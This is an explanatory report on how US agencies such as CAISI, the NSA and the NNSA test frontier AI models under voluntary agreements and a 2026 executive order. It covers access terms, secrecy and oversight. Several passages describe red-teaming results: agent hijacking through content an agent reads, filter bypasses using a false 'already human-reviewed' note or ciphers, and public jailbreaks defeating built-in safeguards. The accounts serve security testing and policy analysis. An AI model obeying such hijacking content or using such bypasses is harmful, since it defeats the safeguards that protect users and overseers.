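# Voluntary Sharing of Frontier AI Models with US Agencies, and the Legal Pressure Behind It

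## What does it mean to share an AI model with a US agency?

The American companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) give parts of the federal government access to them. Government scientists test new models, often before release, for abilities such as hacking or helping someone make a biological weapon. Military, intelligence and nuclear-weapons organisations also run models on classified networks for their own work. No statute requires a company to take part in either arrangement. "Sharing" can mean anything from answering an official's questions to delivering the model itself under armed guard, and what a company stands to lose depends largely on what it has agreed to do.

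### The agencies

Most testing runs through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) in the Commerce Department. The Biden administration set it up as the US AI Safety Institute (AISI) after an executive order of October 2023. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced its conversion into CAISI in June 2025, and NIST (2025) describes its role as industry's "primary point of contact" in government for testing. The name has since changed again. *Does the Trump Administration's Campaign to Rebrand AI as 'Super Intelligence' Matter?* (Hendrix, 2026) describes President Trump's campaign to rename AI "super intelligence", and NIST's web page for the unit is now titled *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. The unit signed its main agreements with AI companies under the names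 AISI or CAISI.

CAISI leads unclassified evaluations, with a focus on cyber, biological and chemical risks. Four other bodies matter here:

- The National Security Agency (NSA), part of the Defense Department, intercepts foreign communications and helps protect the government's most sensitive networks.
- The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), in the Department of Homeland Security, helps defend civilian federal networks and infrastructure such as the power grid.
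- The Pentagon, or Department of Defense, which the government has also called the Department of War since September 2025, buys models for military use.
- The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), in the Energy Department, maintains the nuclear arsenal through three laboratories: Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia.

A model that a company shares with CAISI may reach people from several agencies. According to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* (May 2026), evaluators from across government can join the tests, and they give feedback through an interagency group called the TRAINS Taskforce.

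### Weights, copies and hosted access

A trained AI model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers that training adjusts to make the model perform well. In a study of how to protect weights, the research organisation RAND (2024) singled them out because they embody everything expensive about building a model, namely the computing power, the data and the improvements in method. Someone with a copy avoids those costs and needs only the model's architecture, which is the arrangement of the network into which the weights fit, and computing power to run it. A thief might infer the architecture from the weights themselves, and RAND put the cost of running the models of that time at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments). The holder of a copy can then use the model "without restrictions or monitoring", and the developer cannot take it back.

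Most customers have hosted access, which means they send requests to computers that the developer or its cloud provider runs and get answers back without receiving the model's weights. The developer can log, filter or refuse each request, close the account, or withdraw the model. RAND judged that the size of frontier weights, which fill terabytes of storage, also makes copying them easier to notice or block.

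### Four forms of sharing

A company can answer questions about a model, provide hosted access to it, provide hosted access to a version with safeguards reduced or removed, or put a copy of the weights on computers it does not control. Each option requires the company to give up more than the one before it.

A company can reveal a lot just by answering an agency's questions. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) sorts the non-public information that an evaluator might want into training data, deployment settings, internal test results and safety measures. On internal tests, for example, a company could give a yes-or-no assurance or turn over full reports and transcripts. An agency can use such answers to judge a company's claims and to decide what to test itself, but it cannot check them against the model. Someone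 who stole the agency's files would not get the model, but they might get know-how, which is harder to protect than weights because it isn't held in a single file. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* points out that some of it can leak through a short conversation or a glance at a screen. Descriptions of how a company's filters work would also help anyone trying to get past them.

With hosted access, the agency can run its own tests. In July 2025 CAISI worked with OpenAI on the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product that operates a computer on the user's behalf. CAISI used early access to learn how the system was built, then attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI found two unknown vulnerabilities, which it at first thought were useless to an attacker. It then combined them with "agent hijacking", in which an attacker redirects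 an AI agent through the content it reads, and the attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer systems the agent could reach in that session and impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

The agency can still test only the version of the model that the developer provides. Ordinary safeguards can hide what a model is able to do, and testers cannot try everything a user might type. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) adds that providers may substitute a weaker model without telling anyone when their servers are overloaded, and that updates during an evaluation can invalidate earlier results. The developer also decides how long testers have access. Charnock and colleagues report that the research group Apollo and the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude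 Sonnet 4.5, compared with the 20 business days that a European code of practice treats as appropriate for most evaluations.

Someone who stole the agency's login could use the model until somebody noticed and closed the account, and could take the test questions and results. If the interface also returns log-probabilities (the scores the model uses to choose each word), the thief could work out some details of the model's size and design.

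Testing a model with reduced safeguards can reveal abilities that refusals would hide, but it also creates a risk of misuse. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters around them, so when a model refuses, a tester cannot tell whether it has the ability to help. A "helpful-only" version, which lacks the training to refuse, removes that doubt. Developers "frequently" give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, according to NIST. The fullest public account of this practice concerns the British institute, UK AISI. From May 2025, OpenAI gave it helpful-only variants, unreleased prototypes of its safeguards and the written reasoning of its internal monitoring models, and switched off the system that bans suspicious accounts. UK AISI sent back more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. An attacker with the same access could use the model to help with a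 cyberattack, and Charnock and colleagues raise the case of an evaluator who does so. The testers' notes on how to defeat the safeguards would also be worth stealing. However, the developer keeps the weights and can cut off access.

An agency does not need its own copy of a model to examine the model's internals. Charnock and colleagues note that evaluators can study a model's internal signals through a controlled interface or on the company's premises, while the weights stay on the company's servers. This protection is imperfect, since such deep access might let a skilled evaluator reconstruct some of the weights, but better testing is still a weak argument for giving the agency a copy.

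The stronger argument for giving an agency a model's weights is that it can then use the model on secret data. In January 2025 OpenAI agreed to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos, for researchers at the three nuclear laboratories (Axios, *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs*, 2025). That May, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, OpenAI brought the weights of its o3 model to the laboratory in locked metal briefcases, with armed security. By late August Venado was on a classified network. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) listed the ageing of plutonium among the subjects it would be used to study, and scientists could not have sent that material to a company's servers.

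Venado has no connection to the wider internet, which keeps outsiders away from the weights but also removes the developer's usual way of monitoring how people use its model. The laboratory now has custody of the copy, meaning it controls the computers that store it. Anyone who stole the weights would have the whole model permanently, and the developer's security team would have had no part in guarding them. Commercial clouds built for classified work fall between this arrangement and ordinary hosting, because a contractor may run the computers inside a government network.

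### What the parties sign

The loosest commitment is a public pledge. In July 2023 seven AI companies accepted the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, eight promises they intended to keep until regulation on the same issues came into force. They agreed to have both staff and outsiders red-team their models, which means deliberately attacking them to find weaknesses. They also agreed to work toward sharing information about dangerous capabilities with governments and one another, and to protect unreleased weights as core intellectual property, accessible only to people whose jobs require it. Other promises covered bug reports, labels for AI-generated images and sound, public reporting, research on social harms and useful applications. None of the promises commits a company to give an agency a model. By August 2024 sixteen companies had signed, according to FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic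 enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute*.

The agreements that Anthropic and OpenAI reached with AISI that month went further. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research* announced that they provided for access to major new models before and after release. They were memoranda of understanding (MOUs), which are written statements of what two parties intend to do together. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) calls them "non-legally binding". MOUs normally are not binding, but a court would look at whether the wording shows that the parties meant to be bound, whatever the document is called.

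Under a cooperative research and development agreement (CRADA), a federal laboratory can contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but no money, to work with an outside partner. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* announced CAISI's agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit that builds software for secure computing between organisations. A CRADA can bind both sides. In *Spectrum Sciences & Software v. United States* (2008), the Court of Federal Claims, which hears money claims against the government, treated a company's CRADA with the Air Force as an enforceable contract.

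When an agency buys a service, it normally uses a procurement contract under the government's standard purchasing rules. Courts enforce these contracts, but usually by awarding money, and standard clauses let the government cancel for its own convenience. Congress also allows the Pentagon and some other agencies to sign "other transaction" agreements, which are exempt from most of the purchasing rules and are used mainly for research and prototypes. These agreements are also binding, but it is less settled which court would hear a dispute, because the statute on ordinary contract disputes does not cover them. Under either type of agreement, damages awarded after the fact give little protection to a developer that fears misuse of its model.

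An agency can get deeper access to an AI model through a non-binding agreement than through an enforceable contract. The 2024 MOUs were not binding but covered unreleased frontier models, while a contract may provide only chatbot accounts for office staff.

### Three senses of "voluntary"

Officials and companies call the testing agreements voluntary. They may mean that no law requires a company to take part, that a company faces no penalty for refusing, or that it would agree even without pressure. An agreement can be voluntary in one of these senses but not in the others.

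Developers have no legal duty to share their models under any of the arrangements described so far. NIST tasks CAISI with making "voluntary agreements" with developers, and *Frontier AI Auditing* observes that outside access to frontier systems is still at the developer's discretion.

Whether a company can refuse without penalty is much less clear. The government is a large customer with broad national-security powers, so it can penalize refusal even without a law on testing, as Anthropic found in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon over terms of use. Even a request may be hard to turn down. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold new models back from UK AISI until the US had reviewed them. Outsiders cannot tell what would have happened if the companies had refused.

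The cyber tests under Executive Order 14409, which Trump signed in June 2026, are similarly opaque. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reported that the administration had settled their details by August 3, days after Anthropic and OpenAI disclosed that their AI tools had breached other companies' systems. The text was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so the public could not check whether companies face any consequences for not taking part.

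The evidence on what companies would do without pressure is indirect, but some of it suggests they would still share their models. In 2024 Anthropic let the British institute test Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release, according to a post on X by its co-founder Jack Clark that Jackson quotes, and Britain has far less power over American developers than Washington does. Companies also benefit from testing. CAISI, for example, found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI had missed. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that the federal government should lead the testing of the most advanced systems, through a stronger CAISI.

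But the same document presents federal testing as part of a single national regime, at a time when several states have passed their own AI laws. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed the 2024 agreement, saying it was important for this to happen "at the national level". California's legislature had just passed a safety bill with penalties, and Jackson took the remark as a criticism of that bill. A company may sincerely want federal testing, partly because the alternatives are stricter.

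| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | AI companies accept voluntary commitments at the White House | White House |
| October 2023 | Biden signs the executive order that leads to AISI | NIST |
| August 2024 | Anthropic and OpenAI sign MOUs with AISI | NIST |
| January 2025 | OpenAI agrees to put a model on a Los Alamos supercomputer | Axios |
| June 2025 | Lutnick announces that AISI will become CAISI | NIST |
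| August 2025 | Los Alamos announces that o3 is running on a classified network | Los Alamos National Laboratory |
| Early 2026 | Anthropic and the Pentagon fall out | Vox |
| May 2026 | Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI sign new agreements with CAISI | NIST |
| June 2026 | Trump orders voluntary cyber tests (Executive Order 14409) | Rozen |
| August 2026 | The administration settles the details of the tests | Rozen |
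| September 2026 | The White House asks for US review before UK AISI tests new models | Stan |
| By November 2026 | CAISI takes the name CAISSI | NIST |

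## What do the testing agreements with AISI and CAISI commit each side to?

NIST has announced its testing agreements in short press releases but has not published any of their texts. According to the releases, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI let the government test their models before and after release. The releases include much less about what the government owes in return or how either side can end the agreement. Reports of actual tests supply some of the missing details, mainly about what a company hands over and what it gets back.

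### From the 2024 memoranda to the 2026 agreements

NIST announced that the August 2024 memoranda with OpenAI and Anthropic gave AISI access to "major new models" and provided for joint work on ways to measure and reduce risks. AISI also planned to work with UK AISI to suggest safety improvements to both companies. No public document defines a major new model, so outsiders cannot tell whether the term includes an upgrade to an existing model or a model that a company uses only internally. Altman, quoted in SC Magazine, described OpenAI's deal as "pre-release testing of our future models", without the word "major".

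FedScoop reported that UK AISI shared the results of its June 2024 test of the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet with AISI, under a memorandum between the two institutes. American officials therefore had results on an Anthropic model about two months before reaching an agreement with the company.

When Lutnick turned AISI into CAISI in June 2025, the unit's priorities changed more than its primary role, which FedScoop said at the time looked much the same. At an awards ceremony in late May, Lutnick had promised "a place to go" for anyone asking whether a model was safe and said "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*. But NIST now lists among the unit's tasks assessing the state of international competition in AI, looking for back doors in adversaries' models, and guarding American technology against foreign regulation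 it considers burdensome.

The Trump administration also renegotiated the existing memoranda, as NIST disclosed in May 2026 when it announced the agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to NIST, the new terms reflect Lutnick's directives and the AI Action Plan, the administration's July 2025 policy program. A spokesperson confirmed that the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic "reflect updated MOUs", according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*. So a new administration could reopen the terms, but outsiders have not been able to compare the old text with the new.

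The agreements' stated aims differ. In 2024 NIST wanted to learn how to evaluate and mitigate safety risks. In 2026 it listed information-sharing, voluntary product improvements, and a clear understanding within government of AI capabilities and the state of international competition. An agency that wants to compare American models with Chinese ones needs to measure each model's best performance, and a developer may regard those results as more commercially sensitive than a list of flaws.

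Companies contribute expertise as well as models. Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* describes joint work on evaluation methods alongside the national security tests, and a parallel partnership with UK AISI.

### Which terms are public

| Term | Public | Undisclosed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Access before and after release; CAISI has also tested models that remain unreleased | What counts as a "major" new model |
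| Time | Testers had a "limited period" before release in 2024 | Any minimum period, or notice that a model is coming |
| Safeguards | Developers "frequently" reduce or remove them for testing | Whether a developer has agreed to do so every time |
| Testers | People from across government may take part | Whether a developer can object to an agency or a person |
| Findings | Product improvements are voluntary | Whether a developer must reply to a serious finding or delay a release |
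| Duration and exit | Nothing | Length, renewal and notice of withdrawal |
| Retention | Nothing | How long agencies keep transcripts, results and any copies |

Of these unknowns, the retention terms matter more than the exit clause. The memoranda are probably not enforceable, so a company that wanted to leave could most likely close the testers' account regardless of the exit clause. (NIST calls the three newer documents "agreements", and their legal form is less clear.) But the company could not take back a transcript in which the model explains how to attack a network, or an agency's notes on how to get past the model's filters.

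NIST describes product improvements as "voluntary," which is the best public evidence on whether developers must act on test results. It suggests that CAISI can report a dangerous ability to the developer but cannot use the agreement to block the model's release. As far as anyone can tell, the developer commits only to providing access. The company decides what to do with the results, unless another law or agreement applies.

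The public could request the text under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), which grants a right to federal records with certain exceptions, including one for confidential business information. *Declaration of Deana El-Mallawany* (El-Mallawany, 2026) describes how the non-profit Protect Democracy tried to obtain records on the separate cyber-testing framework under Executive Order 14409. On August 7, the group asked four agencies for the framework's text, the names of participating companies and the legal authority behind it. None had produced a record by September 1, when the group sued. NIST was not one of the four agencies, and the requests did not cover the memoranda, so the CAISI agreements might stay secret even if the group wins its case completely.

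### A test from start to finish

The most detailed public account of a test under these agreements is a technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They published it four weeks after Anthropic released the model on October 22, 2024.

Anthropic gave both institutes access to a pre-release version of the model. The report does not specify how many days the testing lasted, but Anthropic's agreement with AISI was less than eight weeks old when the model came out, so pre-release testing under it must have taken less time than that. The institutes ran separate tests and compared methods and findings. The tests covered biology, hacking, software and AI development, and the strength of the model's safeguards.

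Many of the tests treated the model as an agent, meaning a system that takes a series of actions toward a goal. The testers' software sent the model a description of a task and of the tools it could use, which included a command line, a Python interpreter and, for hacking tasks, a program for reverse-engineering software. The model replied with some reasoning and a proposed action, such as a command to type. The software ran that command on an isolated virtual computer, added the result to the record, and sent the whole record back to the model for the next step. This repeated until the model finished or ran out of time. The institutes did not need to hold the model's weights for this, because the commands ran on the testers' side and the model only had to answer messages.

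Staff began with a practice set of tasks and checked the results by hand for setup problems that might make the model seem weaker than it was. After fixing the prompts and virtual computers, they ran the full set, corrected a few more bugs and wrote up the findings. They also compared the new model with its predecessor and with OpenAI's o1-preview and GPT-4o, all of which were already on the market. If a released model could already do something dangerous, another model with the same ability would add less risk.

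The biology results show why the preparation mattered. US AISI used part of LAB-Bench, a public set of 1,967 multiple-choice questions about practical laboratory research. Without tools, the model scored well below human experts in every category AISI tried except reading tables from research papers. With tools, it beat both the experts and the comparison models on questions about DNA and protein sequences. Testers using only a chat window would have missed this. UK AISI chose not to publish its biology findings.

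NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic's Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reports that most of the publicly known jailbreaks US AISI tried got past the model's built-in safeguards. Jailbreaks are prompts designed to make a model answer requests it was trained to refuse.

US AISI and UK AISI gave Anthropic their initial findings before the release, while it could still have changed its plans. These early findings are the main thing a developer gets from the arrangement. The public got the report a month after the release. The institutes warned readers not to treat the results as a judgment on whether the model was safe or appropriate to release. They had tested a few domains for a short time, and had spent much less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it. Users with more time and money would probably find abilities, and ways around the safeguards, that the testers had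 not.

US AISI and UK AISI (2024) published a similar report on OpenAI's o1 that December. The model solved 45 percent of 40 public hacking challenges, while the best comparison model solved 35 percent. The models in both reports are long out of date, so the reports are useful mainly as a record of how the institutes tested them. NIST has not published as full an account of how it tests current American models.

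### Finding flaws and fixing them

In 2025 CAISI and UK AISI did more work on breaking safeguards and security controls, which can reveal specific flaws for developers to fix. This work led to OpenAI's one-day repair of ChatGPT Agent. The two institutes also attacked the filters that Anthropic uses to stop Claude from helping with biological and other weapons. Anthropic wrote in September 2025 that it had given them unreleased versions of the filters, several configurations of the model ranging from fully protected to unprotected, and live access to the scores the filters use to judge a conversation.

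The testers got past early filters by adding a note falsely claiming that a human had already reviewed the content. They also hid harmful requests in ciphers. One technique worked across many different requests and exposed a weakness that Anthropic could not patch, so the company redesigned its safeguard architecture. An outside tester with only a customer's account might have found some of these attacks, but the filter scores made the search much quicker because the testers could see from them whether each attempt was getting closer.

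NIST's notice, *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), credits the research with concrete security improvements and refers readers to the companies' blog posts for details. The public record of CAISI's findings therefore comes largely from the companies. Both are unusually frank about flaws in their posts, but they describe flaws they had already dealt with. A developer's blog would be unlikely to mention a finding that the developer had rejected or left unfixed.

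OpenAI and Anthropic both acted on what they learned, which is some evidence that the arrangement works without requiring companies to act. These were easy cases, though, because a company loses little by fixing a security hole and its customers benefit. A finding that a finished model was too dangerous to sell would test a voluntary agreement much more, and no public record shows how a developer responded to such a finding from CAISI.

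### Testers from other agencies

By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of leading models that were still unreleased. NIST did not list the evaluations or publish their results. That many evaluations shows that testing had become routine, but each could have been anything from a few days' work on one question to a broad study like the one of Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

The Testing Risks of AI for National Security (TRAINS) Taskforce, which AISI set up in November 2024, brings in expertise that a small standards unit lacks. A virologist or a professional hacker can tell whether a model's answer would work, while a general tester might only notice that it sounds plausible. The taskforce's first members came from the Defense Department (including the NSA), the Energy Department and ten of its national laboratories, the Department of Homeland Security (including CISA),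 and the National Institutes of Health.

Evaluators from these departments may join the tests, so an agreement with a civilian standards agency can open a developer's model to people from military and intelligence agencies. Some of those agencies also carry out cyberattacks, and they could learn from a test how useful the model would be for their own operations. The version they test may have no safeguards. NIST has not said whether testers may take what they learn back to their own agencies for other purposes. A developer might welcome the NSA's help in finding dangerous abilities but not want the agency to use the test to evaluate the model for its own use.

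CAISI's own mandate is to lead unclassified evaluations, but the 2026 agreements also "support testing in classified environments". Some test questions are themselves secret, because an official who asks a model about a particular step in making a weapon reveals that the step matters, and marking the answer right or wrong reveals more. Testers can ask a model such questions only on a system cleared to hold them. The agreements' general wording leaves open whether a developer must put a copy of its weights on that system or can reach it through a cloud that already has clearance.

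### The nuclear tests of Claude

The clearest example of classified testing predates the AISI memoranda and is separate from them. In April 2024, the NNSA began testing whether Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet would reveal information useful for building a nuclear weapon. The agency worked in a top-secret environment and later extended the tests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Anthropic told Axios that November.

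Anthropic can hire biologists to judge whether Claude's answers about viruses are dangerous, but much of what makes an answer about nuclear warheads dangerous is classified. The government knows which answers would help someone build a weapon but mostly cannot tell the company. If the NNSA had only reported that Claude had failed on certain questions, Anthropic's engineers could not have looked at the questions to find out why.

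The NNSA and Anthropic found a partial way around this. The NNSA listed warning signs that separate worrying conversations about nuclear weapons from ordinary ones about energy, medicine or policy, and kept the list's secrecy level low enough for Anthropic's technical staff to see it. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier that automatically sorts conversations. The company wrote in August 2025 that the classifier was 96 percent accurate in preliminary tests and was already running on some of Claude's traffic. The tests used artificial conversations, so the figure is only a rough guide to how the classifier performs with real users.

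Here the government gave the developer something it could not have bought or worked out itself. The public announcements of the CAISI agreements contain no commitment that specific. The nuclear work also shows that a developer can work with several agencies on testing at once, each with its own secrecy rules, even though CAISI is supposed to be industry's main point of contact.

### Who writes the tests and who sees the results

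Congress and the administration give CAISI $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart receives, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). CAISI relies on partners for part of the work. Scale AI, which builds tests and training data for AI, signed a CRADA with it in February 2025. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes the first result, a chemistry test called DualChem.

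DualChem has 600 questions on subjects such as designing and synthesizing molecules, where the same answer could serve a good or a bad purpose. The government chose the field. Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They answered roughly half correctly, and the best scored about 67 percent. Even when they recognized a question as potentially dangerous, the models usually answered it. Scale had expected models to refuse more often when the risk was high and the benefit low, but found no such pattern.

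Scale withholds the test questions so that developers cannot train on them. Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that models "overfit" to widely distributed tests, meaning they learn the test without gaining the ability it is supposed to measure. Jake Taylor, whom El-Mallawany identifies as CAISI's founding director, argued in August 2026 that the government should establish public, standardized testing tools because the value of trusted, independent standards outweighed any risk from disclosure. Both concerns are reasonable, and an agency could partly address them by publishing its methods and scores while keeping the questions secret, which the 2024 reports came close to doing.

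CAISI, by contrast, has since published less about American models. The models named in its recent assessments are Chinese: DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2 and, according to NIST's list, GLM-5.3, which came out in August. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covers another Chinese model, from Moonshot AI, and shows that the two governments still test together. An Associated Press report carried by ABC News said in November 2026 that the unit had stopped publishing its research and that Congress had begun asking why in August. That slightly overstates the change, because NIST has since sought comments on a draft guide to measuring "uplift", the help a model gives someone beyond what they already know, and the unit has issued advice on handling incidents during training and testing.

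CAISI can study these models without an agreement and publish what it likes, because their developers release the weights to anyone. When it tests an American developer's models, it may have to weigh publishing the results against keeping the company's cooperation. The agreements might restrict what CAISI can publish, or officials might have decided to hold the results back. Outsiders cannot tell which without the text of the agreements.

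The results can still influence government decisions. NIST lists a memorandum between CAISI and the General Services Administration (GSA), the government's central purchasing agency, to support the evaluation of models that GSA buys for USAi, a platform on which federal employees use AI. CAISI therefore advises a customer of the companies whose models it tests. Nothing public indicates whether CAISI can use findings from voluntary pre-release tests when it advises GSA.

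The people who receive the findings have changed too. In April 2026 Collin Burns, who had worked at Anthropic, was CAISI's director for four days. His successor, Chris Fall, announced the May agreements and resigned within months, and the head of NIST has been acting in his place since. In October Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report by The Information that three senior CAISI officials would move to the White House and report to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Lutnick had invited both men to help manage CAISI six months earlier, and a White House official blamed the move on poor coordination with the Commerce Department. Two former officials told the Associated Press that by November the White House had asked CAISI's officials to report informally to one of its offices.

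Supporters of the change think it could bring the unit more attention and money. Critics fear that the White House could weaken or withhold findings to please the industry. The change also matters to developers. OpenAI and Anthropic first agreed in 2024 to show their unreleased models to a technical institute with no power to regulate them, but the officials who now supervise that work also help decide how the president treats their companies.

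## What does the June 2026 executive order add to voluntary testing?

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its new model Mythos from the public because it was so good at finding security flaws in software. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026) calls it the first model to trigger panic, and by early May OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had matched it. After spending its first year undoing Biden's AI safety policies, the Trump administration began planning a formal government role in vetting new models, and in late April officials briefed executives from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Some officials wanted the government to get new models first but have no power to block their release, and the order Trump eventually signed is close to that.

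Agencies also had reason to want to use Mythos, since a tool that finds flaws can help defenders patch them. But in March the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk. That finding bars a supplier from certain government systems because an adversary might sabotage them through its product. By late April the White House was drafting guidance that would let agencies get around the finding and use new Anthropic models. So officials were still working out how agencies could use Mythos while they decided how the government should review models like it.

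The government also wanted to depend less on developers during tests. A former federal official told CyberScoop (*Trump postpones executive order focused on AI security*) that earlier evaluations had involved "a lot of hand holding", with companies explaining what they expected a model to do. The government now felt ready to take the model and test it without that help.

### The draft Trump refused to sign

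On May 21, Trump called off the signing of an order about three hours before the ceremony, when some invited executives were already flying to Washington. According to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* (2026), he had spoken since the previous evening with Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, xAI's Elon Musk and David Sacks, his former AI czar and still an adviser. Trump told reporters that he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating and that a voluntary review might become mandatory.

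The draft leaked within days, and Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* printed it in full. It let developers give the government access to a model for up to 90 days before other outsiders received it. Axios' *Scoop: Trump AI executive order seeks early government access to advanced models* (2026) had earlier reported the period as "at least 90 days", a minimum rather than a maximum.

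Trump signed a revised version on June 2. WIRED's *This Is How Trump Finally Signed the AI Executive Order* credits White House chief of staff Susie Wiles, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross with reviving it. Executives at several of the largest AI companies helped by telling the administration it could not put off an order forever. The new text cut the 90-day period to 30 days. Some industry officials had wanted 14, according to a client briefing by the lobbying firm BGR (2026). Sacks called the shorter period "a game changer" because companies could take part without delaying their releases.

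The only other notable difference BGR found is that the signed text provides for consulting NIST through the Secretary of Commerce instead of going directly to its director. The statement that the order creates no licensing system is identical in both versions. Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reports that Sacks and Ryan Baasch, a White House economic official, pushed for that language, but if so, they had won it before the May ceremony. BGR's Sean Cooksey, a former counsel to Vice President JD Vance, concluded that Sacks had won a delay but "lost the war when practically the same document was signed anyway".

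### The classified benchmark

All of the order's provisions on testing models before release are in Section 3. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), as published in the Federal Register, gave the Treasury, the Pentagon (through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (through CISA) 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring how good AI models are at hacking. They also had to set the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes this determination after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others at the Pentagon.

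This is a large change from CAISI's agreements, because NIST is now only one of several bodies the lead departments consult. An industry source asked Axios why the Treasury had a leading role in finding and fixing security flaws, which CISA and NIST normally handle. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) suggests the reason may be Bessent's personal influence over AI policy since Mythos.

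Secrecy protects the benchmark much as it protects the nuclear and chemistry test questions. But because the threshold is classified, a developer cannot tell in advance whether a model in training will cross it. The order lets officials share their assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate", so a company may learn its model's result without learning how officials chose the threshold.

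Outsiders also cannot tell how often new models will meet the threshold. In CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order*, Sacks describes an understanding with the White House that the order would apply only to models that are a "meaningful step-change" in hacking ability, such as Mythos, not to each new version of an existing model. The order does not contain that limit. The officials who set the threshold could adopt it, but they could also choose a score that most new frontier models reach.

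The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with nobody outside to catch errors. The order is less clear about who does what. Three departments develop the benchmark together, and the NSA director's "determination" could mean the threshold, the status of each model, or both. However, everyone with a formal say works for the executive branch. A developer that sees its own results might spot a mistake, but it has a stake in the result.

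The Federation proposes that the Pentagon appoint federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, to assess the evaluation standards. Agencies would still make the final decision. These centers have secure buildings and experienced staff, and restrictions on outside work keep them from depending on AI companies for money. But they depend on the government, and some already work for the agencies they would be checking. They would probably be good at finding technical errors and less good at resisting pressure from the Pentagon. An extra assessment would also take time, and the review lasts only 30 days.

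Lawmakers disagree about whether the NSA should lead the testing. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat on the Senate Intelligence Committee, praised the decision to put it in charge of classified testing. Representative Lori Trahan, who co-sponsored a bill to give the work to a civilian-led body, argued that AI oversight should happen where people can see and question it.

### Thirty days before whom?

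Under the order, a developer asks the government whether a model it is building counts as a covered frontier model. If so, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners", which would be companies and institutions that need an early start on their defenses. The developer releases the model to everyone else later.

Many news reports shortened this to 30 days before public release. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) keeps the order's wording, which counts the 30 days back from release to trusted partners. Under that wording, if trusted partners had a model for a month before the public did, the government could have had it for two months. WIRED described the government's 30 days as exclusive, and the order's sequence supports that, since the partners are supposed to get the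 model after the government does.

The order sets no minimum review time. A developer that gave the NSA three days would still be within "up to 30 days", and the order doesn't entitle the agency to more. The Congressional Research Service warns that reviews may miss risks if they are too short, if a major developer declines to take part, or if officials define covered models too narrowly.

The order also doesn't define "access," which could mean an account on the developer's servers or a copy of the weights on the NSA's. It makes access subject to "appropriate" requirements on confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk, intellectual property, use and nondisclosure, but leaves officials to write them. The Congressional Research Service says companies that take part may face more probing questions about how they built and tested a model.

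### Trusted partners

Under the order, developers and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access to a model like Mythos can help a partner such as a bank or an electricity company find and fix holes in its systems before attackers have a similar tool. Without the order, a developer that held back a model could choose its early users alone.

Frazier and Rozenshtein, both law professors, support the review but warn that letting officials help choose partners gives them "a lever to pick winners and losers". A utility left out would be less prepared for attacks its competitors had already studied. The Federation of American Scientists points out that the order has no criteria for partners, so a rejected company could not show that officials had treated it unfairly. The federation wants NIST to consult the NSA and CISA, then publish criteria based on what an organization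 does.

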